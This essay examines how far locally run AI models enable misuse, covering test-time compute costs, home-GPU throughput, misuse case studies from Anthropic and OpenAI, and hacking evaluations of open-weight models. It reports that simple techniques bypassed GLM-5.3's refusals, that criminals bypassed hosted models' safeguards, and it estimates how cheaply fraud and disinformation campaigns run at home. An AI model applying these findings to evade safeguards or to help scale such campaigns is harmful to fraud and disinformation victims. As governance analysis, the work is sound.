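Local models fall furthest behind on long projects, which also take the most computation. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. It increases when the model reasons for longer, takes more steps with its tools or makes several attempts. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that if capability comes increasingly from test-time compute, a downloaded model is less useful to someone who has only one machine to run it on. If he is right, hardware will limit what people do with local models even where authorities cannot.

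### Ord's argument

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, started from reports that ever larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 kept improving as they spent more computation on each question. The argument has four steps:

1. New capability comes more from test-time compute and less from bigger training runs.
2. A developer pays for training once, but somebody has to pay for test-time compute on every task.
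3. People who download or steal a model's weights avoid the cost of training it, but not the cost of running it.
4. As running costs come to dominate, the weights alone become less useful and less dangerous.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* provides some direct evidence for the first step. It compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model it was probably built on. The reasoning model scored 34 points higher on difficult mathematics problems. Only 6 of those points remained when both models wrote answers of the same length, and the other 28 came from writing up to 30 times as much. On GPQA Diamond, longer answers accounted for 15 of the 24 points gained. The comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, and newer models may differ.

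Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more test-time compute improves a model about as much as five times more training compute. By that rule, a company that can use a hundred times as much compute on each task as a home user gets the equivalent of 25 times more training compute. The rule also implies that training-compute thresholds are less reliable, because a model trained well below the threshold could perform like one above it if its user ran it with enough test-time compute.

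The third step depends on how much work the user wants the model to do. In the formula from Sardana and colleagues, the compute needed for training and the compute needed for running a model both grow with its number of parameters, so token counts give a rough comparison of the two. Ord estimates that a model like GPT-4 is trained on about 10 trillion tokens. A thousand tasks of 25 million tokens each total 25 billion tokens, or 0.25% of that. Free weights therefore still save a small user nearly all the compute needed to train and run the model. Running takes more compute than training only for someone who uses the model on roughly a commercial scale.

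The argument also depends on developers spending the extra computation when customers use the model. If they spend it on generating training data instead, some of the gain ends up in the weights, as it did when DeepSeek trained small models on R1's answers. The model must also benefit from more computation, and many methods stop helping after a point.

Ord later softened the conclusion in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), where he expects test-time compute to reduce the risks of open-weight models only "somewhat". He adds that some misuse could become easier. A person who needs good answers to only a few questions, for example about chemical or biological weapons, can use a lot of compute on each one, so more models become good enough for the purpose.

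### What one gaming card can do in a day

At 127 tokens per second, an RTX 3090 running Qwen4-35B-A3B writes about 11 million tokens a day. A hacking task with a budget of 25 million tokens would take 2.3 days. But this assumes the model writes every token in the budget, and most budgets count tokens differently.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that allowed models up to 50 million tokens on a single hacking exercise. The limits include input, output and reasoning tokens. An agent repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The earlier conversation counts as input again on each turn, so input usually makes up most of the total.

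Reading is much faster than writing. InsiderLLM measured the same card reading 4,614 tokens per second. If the model writes one token in every 20, the sum becomes:

- 1.25 million tokens of output at 127 per second: 2.7 hours
- 23.75 million tokens of input at 4,614 per second: 1.4 hours

The task takes about four hours instead of 2.3 days. If the model writes one token in five, the task takes 12 hours. The card can also skip most of the reading, because the key-value cache already holds the earlier conversation. But with 8,000 tokens already in the conversation, InsiderLLM's speeds fell to 121 tokens per second for writing and 4,125 for reading, and the agent must also wait for its tools to finish. McFadyen and colleagues replaced old parts of the conversation with a summary once the conversation reached 130,000 tokens. A 24 GB card with room for about 32,000 tokens would have to summarise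 much sooner, and the agent could lose details it needs.

A gaming PC that draws 500 watts would use less than 40 cents of electricity in four hours at typical American prices. A host running gpt-oss-120b would charge about $4.40 for the same tokens, before any discount for cached input, based on the list prices in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that hacking runs on frontier models, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. So cost doesn't stop an individual from attempting one such task at home or through a hosted service.

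### Why data centres are cheaper per token

Each time a data-centre chip reads the model's weights, it generates the next token for dozens of users, which is called batching. In oaoage's figures for Qwen4, an Nvidia H200 generated 2,660 tokens per second across 64 requests, eight times its speed with a single request.

Suppose an H200 costs $3 an hour to rent, and consider only the 1.25 million tokens of output in the hacking task:

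| Hardware | Time for one task alone | Time for 64 tasks | Cost per task when running 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 at home, one at a time | 2.7 hours | 7.3 days | about 25 cents of electricity |
| Rented H200, all at once | 1.1 hours | 8.4 hours | about 40 cents of rent |

The rent covers the chip, the building and the power, while the home figure leaves out the price of the computer. Based on the chips' rated power, the H200 uses about a tenth as much electricity per token as the RTX 3090. Running a single task on the H200 would cost over $3, so the saving depends on keeping the chip busy.

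Batching also lowers the cost of output relative to input. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test of AI agents, counts an output token as twice the cost of a fresh input token, and a cached input token as a tenth. Claude Opus 5.5's list price for output is five times its price for input. On the RTX 3090, however, writing a token takes 36 times as long as reading one. Home hardware is therefore at its greatest disadvantage on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

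Home users can batch as well. *EdgeReasoning* (2025), a study of reasoning models on small devices, points out that several attempts can run in parallel on idle parts of the chip without taking proportionally longer. But memory limits how many can run at once. Qwen4 leaves less than 2 GB free on a 24 GB card, enough for perhaps two more long conversations. A more heavily compressed model would leave more.

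Running thousands of agents at once is much harder. A thousand agents running at about 42 tokens per second each, the speed an H200 gives them, would need 16 H200s, or about 330 RTX 3090s working at their single-user speed. The RTX 3090s alone would draw 115 kilowatts, far more than a house can supply. The sensible choice is to rent, which leaves a record with a cloud company. But 16 chips are a small order, and even 5,000 agents would need only about 80 H200s, roughly a tenth of the amount at which the US rule on foreign data centres begins to apply.

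### Falling costs and patient users

Ord treats the cost of running a capable model as a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months. If an RTX 3090 could run a model that good, it would take four days to generate 43 million tokens and 11 hours to generate 5 million.

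Epoch AI has doubts about how far distillation can improve small models. Below some number of parameters, a model may be too small for general agent work however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle.

Another objection is that Ord's argument mixes two reasons models now use more tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of the increase comes from models taking on larger tasks, which also take people longer. It reserves the term "inference scaling" for getting better results by spending more relative to what a human would cost.

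AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in hacking and software tasks, the fewest tokens any tested agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour's work took millions and a week's work took billions. If one token in 20 is output, an RTX 3090 can process about 6 million tokens an hour, or a billion a week. So one card running day and night can process tokens at roughly the rate an agent would need to keep pace with one skilled person. But AISI's figures come from frontier models, and a local model may need more tokens or fail altogether.

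Within a model's ability, twice as much work costs about twice as much, but near the limit of that ability each further gain costs far more. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examined data from METR, which measures the length of task AI can complete. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 per hour on tasks that take two hours. The increase is more informative than the figures themselves, which Ord warns may be several times too high because METR estimated them from an older and more expensive model.

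A patient user can wait, and many harmful uses need few tokens. Several people can also pool their machines if the work divides easily. Ten home computers can make ten separate attempts at a problem, or work on ten different problems, without exchanging anything until the end. They can't speed up one long attempt much, because each step depends on the one before. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget across separate attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, such as a software project.

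### How far small models improve with more computation

*PaCoRe* is the most striking case of a small model catching up through test-time compute. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PaCoRe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to combine its own attempts at a problem:

1. The model makes 32 separate attempts.
2. The program keeps only the conclusion of each, so that all of them fit in the model's context.
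3. The model reads the conclusions and makes four new attempts.
4. It reads those four conclusions and writes a final answer.

Using more test-time compute raised one model's score on problems from HMMT, an American mathematics competition, from 75.4% to 94.5%, just above GPT-5's. The model used about 1.8 million tokens per problem, while GPT-5 used 16,000. A home graphics card generating 127 tokens per second would need about four hours per problem, or less if it ran several attempts in parallel.

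| Test | 8B model, one attempt | 8B model, most computation | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.4 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 70.6 | 78.2 | 83.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 26.0 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 33.3 | 48.0 | 71.1 |

The small model improved on all four tests but remained far behind on the last two. More attempts don't help when a question depends on a fact the model never learned.

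The way test-time compute is used matters as well as the amount. When Hu and colleagues took the most common answer from repeated attempts by the earlier version of the model, the HMMT score peaked at 85.9% with 16 attempts and was slightly lower with 256. This method fails whenever the most common answer is wrong. *ParaThinker* (2025) found that a single line of reasoning also soon stops improving, and that separate lines of reasoning performed better. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters and found no method that was always best. But with the best method for each model, scores kept rising with the compute budget.

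Yang and colleagues gave five cheaper models up to four times their normal budget and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. None of the five fits on a gaming graphics card, though gpt-oss-120b runs on a desktop AI box. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved from 77% to 87%, but Opus scored 95% and cost less per problem at DeepSeek's peak prices. In programming, making two attempts and keeping the one that passed more of the example tests raised the average score by six points. Letting the model choose among three attempts lowered the score by nine points, mostly because the model often didn't pick one.

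More computation did not raise the average score on agent tasks. Opus completed 92.5% of everyday tasks across several apps. DeepSeek completed 49%, or 51% with extra planning, and the others did much worse. Two models usually failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the test is weak evidence about whether better planning would have helped them. On harder command-line tasks, Opus scored 43% and DeepSeek 10%. Extra planning left DeepSeek's score unchanged, and having it review its own work every two steps lowered the score to zero. The other four models solved none of these tasks.

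Results on hacking exercises are more mixed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that most of the successes by the models it examined came within 2.5 million tokens, and that doubling the budget added almost no further successes. But in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving new exercises after 800 tool calls, while most models had stopped improving by about 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash runs on a desktop AI box when heavily compressed.

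Newer models seem better able to use large token budgets. AISI and the security company Irregular found that frontier models from November 2025 onwards could productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical tests allowed, whereas the performance of older models levelled off early. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a simulated attack on a company network, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. If local models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, the best of them may now be starting to benefit from budgets this large.

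### When the model is the limit and when the machine is

If a model's score has stopped rising with more test-time compute, more hardware will not help. This is usually true of local models on questions that need broad expert knowledge, on long conversations and on most long agent tasks. A thousand gaming cards running the same model would mostly produce similar failures. Only a better model would help, so the capability lag matters more than the user's budget.

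Computation matters more on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and the result can be checked, for example by running a test program or seeing whether a server grants access. These tasks include competition mathematics, short programs and the easier hacking exercises. A single home machine can often do them, given hours or days.

Available compute becomes the main limit when someone wants a lot of this work done quickly, for example by running thousands of agents at once or carrying out long attacks on many networks in the same week. Ord's argument is strongest in these cases. Limited compute offers much less protection against one patient person with a few tasks that a local model can already do.

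## Misuse that needs nothing but a running model

Some tasks that a single home machine can handle are harmful, such as writing fraudulent emails or fake social media posts. The larger the share of AI misuse that consists of such tasks, the more governments have to worry about capable models on private computers. The evidence gives a rough idea of how much misuse could be carried out on a home machine, but shows very little about how much actually is.

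### What each kind of misuse requires

Misuse can be sorted into four groups by what it takes:

- Large-scale training, when nobody has yet released a model with the necessary ability.
- Light fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, for example to remove its refusals or copy one person's voice. This can take as little as a few hours on a single graphics card.
- Inference alone, when an existing model will do and everything else is easy to get, such as email addresses and social media accounts.
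- Inference plus something scarce, such as a laboratory, a lot of money, or access to a computer network or private database.

Fine-tuning is a weak barrier to misuse because once one person has fine-tuned a model and shared it, others only have to run it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes users of criminal forums installing "uncensored" models that someone else had prepared.

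| Misuse | What the model does | What else it takes | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and phishing | Writes messages and keeps conversations going | Contact details, a way to receive money | Inference alone |
| Influence operations | Writes posts, comments and articles | Accounts and, for any effect, an audience | Inference alone |
| Harassment | Writes abuse and false stories | The victim's accounts or address | Inference alone |
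| Sexual extortion | Makes fake nude images | Photographs of the victim, a way to receive money | Inference alone |
| Intrusion | Finds weaknesses and runs commands | A way into the target's systems | Inference plus access |
| Mass surveillance | Sorts and summarises people's data | Data from phone networks or state records | Inference plus access |
| Weapons development | Writes software, plans and documents | Materials, equipment and testing | Inference plus hardware or a laboratory |

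Individual cases don't always follow the table. A fraud that begins inside a company's email system requires access to that system, and a government can monitor dissidents using only their public posts.

### Puri's simulated campaigns

Puri, a researcher at the American institute RAND, estimated how much computing power such misuse takes. Puri first measured how fast models were shrinking, using a Hugging Face leaderboard of more than 5,000 open models and their average scores on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that beat a given score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year, roughly from 2024 to 2025. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%.

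Puri then simulated four campaigns, using historical cases to set their scale and models of up to 30 billion parameters to write the text.

| Campaign | Historical case | Simulated work |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing aimed at one company | A 2015 fraud that cost the American firm Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens in 15–30 days |
| Disinformation botnet | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit in two weeks | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens in 15–30 days |
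| Fake nude images | DeepNude, a 2019 program with over 95,000 downloads in its first week | 75,000–150,000 images in 50–100 days |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone calls in the cloned voice of someone the victim knows | Transcribing speech, writing a reply and speaking it within 1–2 seconds |

To find out what each campaign would need, Puri measured the arithmetic and memory traffic involved in generating a piece of text, an image or a stretch of speech on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017. The rest is a simple calculation:

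required speed = total work for all the generated items ÷ time available

Puri repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table and took the middle 95% of the results. Puri then multiplied the upper limit by ten to allow for extra work, such as researching victims or reasoning at length, and divided the lower limit by ten to allow for more efficient software.

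A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip was enough for a large part of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s would exceed the highest estimate for all four, and Puri notes that they would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. US export controls covered neither chip.

The speeds measured on the RTX 3090 suggest the text campaigns are even easier than that. The largest version of the botnet requires 10 million tokens, which Qwen4-35B-A3B could write in about 22 hours on that card. The largest phishing campaign would take 27 hours. Even a phone generating 31 tokens per second could write the botnet's posts in under four days, if it didn't overheat.

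Governments might respond by lowering compute thresholds to cover such campaigns. Puri argues that this would disrupt ordinary work, because each of five common business and academic workloads needs more computation than any of the campaigns. The published figures support a weaker claim, that a limit low enough to cover the botnet would also cover a good deal of ordinary research and business. The botnet takes between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations, counting two operations per weight for each token. Puri puts a protein-structure project at 10^17 to 10^18 and the training of a recommendation engine at 10^18 to 10^19. But a day of call-centre transcription needs at most 10^14, and a day of screening a company's email for phishing at most 10^15, both well below the botnet.

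Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns, and that high benchmark scores don't always mean a model is useful. The simulation covers only computing power. In the phishing campaign, for example, the attacker already controls the company email accounts, and getting them could be harder than writing the emails. Matching the number of Brexit tweets also doesn't mean matching their influence, which is uncertain.

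### Whether small models write well enough

Short persuasive text doesn't seem to need a large model. Puri cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found diminishing returns to model size for persuading people with a single political message. Models with as few as 7 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop, were more persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models.

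*Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reviews a test of election disinformation written by Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-2, all small models from 2023. In more than half of cases, people could not tell it from human writing. The paper also describes a Russian-backed propaganda outlet that published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it began using GPT-3, a hosted OpenAI model from 2020. The articles remained as persuasive as before. Today's local models are much more capable than GPT-3.

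The evidence on phishing is less direct. Heiding and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude 3.5 could write targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Puri points out that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on LM Arena. But voters there judge how helpful answers are, so the ranking only suggests that a local model would do as well at phishing. Success with one email also doesn't show that a model can deceive someone for weeks, and the small model in the *PaCoRe* tests was much weaker than GPT-5 in long conversations.

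Criminals can get round this weakness by giving the difficult parts to people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men and sent them to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers' records suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this.

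### How many published cases needed only inference

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed recent collection of cases, covering operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes 37 cases, not counting distillation of Anthropic's models.

| Area | Cases | What the operators had besides a model |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 10 | Social media data and, in some cases, phone-network or police data |
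| Influence operations | 9 | Fake accounts and websites, sometimes radio or television stations |
| Intrusion | 6 | Stolen passwords and keys, or flaws in the targets' systems |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | In most cases hardware, suppliers or links to the defence industry |
| Biology | 5 | In most cases links to research institutions |
| Fraud | 1 | Dating apps, payment systems and paid workers |

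None of the operators had to train a large model. The nine influence operations and the one fraud case come closest to needing only inference, and they make up 10 of the 37 cases, or 27%. Three of the surveillance cases and one of the weapons cases consisted mainly of turning public posts, articles and documents into reports. Including them brings the total to 14, or 38%.

These percentages cover only the cases Anthropic chose to publish. The company calls them the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones, so we can't infer from a single fraud case how common fraud is. OpenAI's February collection has seven cases: two scams, four covert influence operations and one set of accounts that drafted deceptive emails to US officials and policy analysts. All seven consisted mostly of producing or translating text, so the inference-only share of OpenAI's cases alone would be at or near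 100%.

Some of Anthropic's cases would have been easy to run at home. One man in rural Bangladesh used a program to generate fake political news in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. He produced at least 1,500 headlines and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. Even at 10,000 tokens a batch, a model running on an RTX 3090 could generate that much in a little over two hours. If the local model's Bengali was good enough, he would not have needed any accounts.

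The fraud was much larger. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which 4,700 invented people, all played by Claude, talked to at least 25,000 users. These personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If each message took 40 tokens to write and required the model to read 1,500 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation, one RTX 3090 would need about 17 days to write them all, so two could keep up on average. They would fall behind at busy times unless they answered several users at once. The studio also paid real people to make video calls, and a model less capable than Claude suggested replies for them to send.

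### Cases in which the operators used local models

Three of Anthropic's 37 cases involved a model running on the operators' own equipment. The most serious was in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and could write a dossier on the owner of any phone number without a warrant. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account ended Claude's help with the software but did not affect the surveillance.

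In another case, a Chinese defence researcher connected a model on an internal network to software for planning attacks on air defences. In the third, a group in Russia was developing a swarm of armed drones, each with a small language model on board to decide when to attack, observe or return. Anthropic doesn't state what hardware any of the three used. A small model on a drone must run on modest hardware, but a national intelligence service can afford a server.

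Local models also came up in one of OpenAI's seven cases. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports claimed that police teams in one province had tried several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this. DeepSeek-R1 needs a server, while Qwen2.5 comes in sizes for anything from a phone to a server.

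Four of the 44 cases (9%) involved models that the operators ran themselves or said they had tried. Anthropic and OpenAI learned of all four because the people involved also used a hosted model. If the Chinese user had edited the status reports with Qwen, OpenAI would probably never have seen them.

Evidence from criminal forums suggests that local models were still unpopular in early 2026. Check Point Research found many users experimenting with them to avoid bans and keep their work private, but most were disappointed. Users estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000 and complained that the models made things up. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Forum members with explicitly criminal aims generally still preferred commercial models.

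Products advertised as independent may still depend on a hosted service. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers present as a separate model for criminals, relied on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed.

These findings may already be out of date. The models Check Point names, such as WizardLM 33B and OpenHermes 2.5, date from 2023 and are far weaker than Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen4. The security company Flashpoint, by contrast, reports that criminals are leaving public forums and building models without safeguards on private machines. Both accounts could be true of different people, since Check Point also says the most capable criminals leave few traces in open forums.

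Some groups use hosted models even when they have alternatives. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese influence campaigns that used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres and tariffs. Free Chinese models could have written these short comments, and the operators had to use VPNs to reach ChatGPT from China. OpenAI could not determine why they chose ChatGPT.

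### Why nobody can calculate the true share

Providers can search hosted conversations for misuse, but not those on private machines. The share of local misuse that appears in published cases therefore depends on how often investigators detect each kind:

apparent local share = (local cases × local detection rate) ÷ (local cases × local detection rate + hosted cases × hosted detection rate)

Nobody knows what share of hosted or local operations investigators detect. If there were 1,000 of each, and investigators detected one in ten of the hosted ones but only one in 200 of the local ones, they would find 100 hosted operations and 5 local ones. Local models would then seem to account for about 5% of misuse when the true figure was 50%. With the same detection rates, an apparent share of 9% would mean that local operations were twice as common as hosted ones. If the two rates were equal, the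 true share would also be 9%.

This problem has existed since people could first download language models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI monitored public forums for misuse of GPT-2 while releasing the model in stages. The company found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. It added that this did not rule out misuse, because state-backed groups in particular are hard to observe.

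Investigators can also start from the harm and work back. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates attacks after they happen. This approach can find operations that never used a hosted model, but investigators can seldom tell from a finished email or post which model wrote it. Sokhansanj cites a survey of the 2024 elections that found uses of generative AI in 80% of the countries that voted. In most of those incidents, nobody had identified the model. Sokhansanj concludes that direct evidence about local misuse is limited and that researchers mostly extrapolate from AI in general.

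Police figures have a similar gap. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion of losses to business email fraud in 2023. That total includes fraud using emails that people wrote themselves, though Puri cites it as evidence of a growing AI threat. The security company SlashNext counted a 1,265% rise in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023. ChatGPT came out during that period, but the timing alone can't show how many of the messages a model wrote or where the model ran.

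### Counting incidents and measuring harm

A few cases cause most of the harm from inference-only misuse, so even a complete list of incidents would not show how much harm it does. The Chinese law-enforcement user told ChatGPT that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI also traced six tweets to a single ChatGPT prompt by a Russian propaganda network. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The audience therefore mattered much more than the text. Anthropic likewise found that influence operations reached the most people when state media broadcast their material.

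By contrast, an intrusion at an airline gave one criminal group access to systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, and the Malian system covered most of a country. Both required access that few people have, as well as a model. Misuse that needs only a running model therefore probably makes up a larger share of incidents than of harm.

Fraud and harassment are likely exceptions. Fraud losses add up across many victims, even when most people ignore the messages. View counts are a poor measure of harassment because a post that nobody shares can still frighten the person it targets. The same Chinese user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up, and OpenAI thought those claims were worth taking seriously.

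To estimate the share of incidents that involve locally run models, researchers would need a random sample of fraud reports, extortion complaints and accounts removed by social networks. For each one, investigators would record whether the offender used AI, which model it was and where it ran. Seized computers would be especially useful because they may still hold model files and saved conversations. Victim surveys could cover unreported crimes. Providers could help by publishing totals for all the misuse they detect, sorted into common categories, instead of a selection of striking cases. Download counts, such as DeepNude's 95,000, are a poor substitute because they show how far a program spread but not how many people used it against someone.

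Estimating the share of harm requires more information about each incident in the sample, including the money lost, the number of victims and how badly it affected them. It also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the model. The fraud against Ubiquiti and the Brexit botnet both predate language models that could write convincing emails or posts. If criminals committed a similar fraud today with a local model writing the emails, the model's contribution would be only the losses beyond what they could have caused without it.

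## Cyberattacks and biological weapons: what locally run models add

Fraud and propaganda mostly need fluent text, which small models have been able to write for years. Breaking into a well-maintained computer system or making a dangerous pathogen takes expert knowledge, so the model's capability matters much more. The strongest open-weight models are now good at hacking, but they need a server. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card are less capable, and no model can do the laboratory work that a biological weapon requires.

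### How far the largest open-weight models trail in hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two large open-weight models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed models. It finds that they perform on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

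AISI used two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in websites or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, while the hardest eight require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

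The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never a frontier model for hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a stalled model lacks hacking skill or loses track during a long task. The network also has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

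The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, but well below that of the strongest American models of July 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
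| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CTF Archive consists of hacking puzzles. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the official fix, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from making V8 crash to running arbitrary code.

In early coverage for *Alert*, Sivesind (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range at finding vulnerabilities as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. CAISI's figures show a much larger difference in turning a known vulnerability into an exploit.

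Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap a few weeks later. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, running arbitrary code, whereas the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones" it averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

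### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

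Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September. The main result, reported in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), is that the model GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%). A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview dates from April, so on this test an open-weight model had caught up in about four months.

The two models differ much more in their safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from that comparison, but CAISI had already tested GLM-5.3 separately and rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

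GLM-5.3 still has difficulty with longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better.

None of these models fits on ordinary consumer hardware. Even at 4.9 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 fits on no consumer machine except the $10,000 Mac, and GLM-5.3 is presumably the same size because it has the same base. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at eight bits per weight on rented data-centre chips. At that precision, the weights alone take up about 744 GB, which requires six H200s.

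GLM-5.3 also has a lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash. Anthropic found that this version built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026). The article doesn't give the model's size, and "Flash" in the name doesn't mean it fits on a gaming card, since DeepSeek V4 Flash is too big for one. If GLM-5.3 Flash does fit, it would be the strongest evidence yet that people can run a model with dangerous hacking ability at home.

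### Hacking with models that fit at home

Governments have mostly tested the largest open-weight models, so there is less evidence about small ones. The best evidence comes from Lebovic's unpublished hacking scenarios, where Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, sometimes beat Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker often needs only one way in, so a model that succeeds occasionally can be more useful than its average score suggests. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B are probably better at hacking than Qwen3.6 because they are better at programming, but programming scores are only a rough guide to hacking ability.

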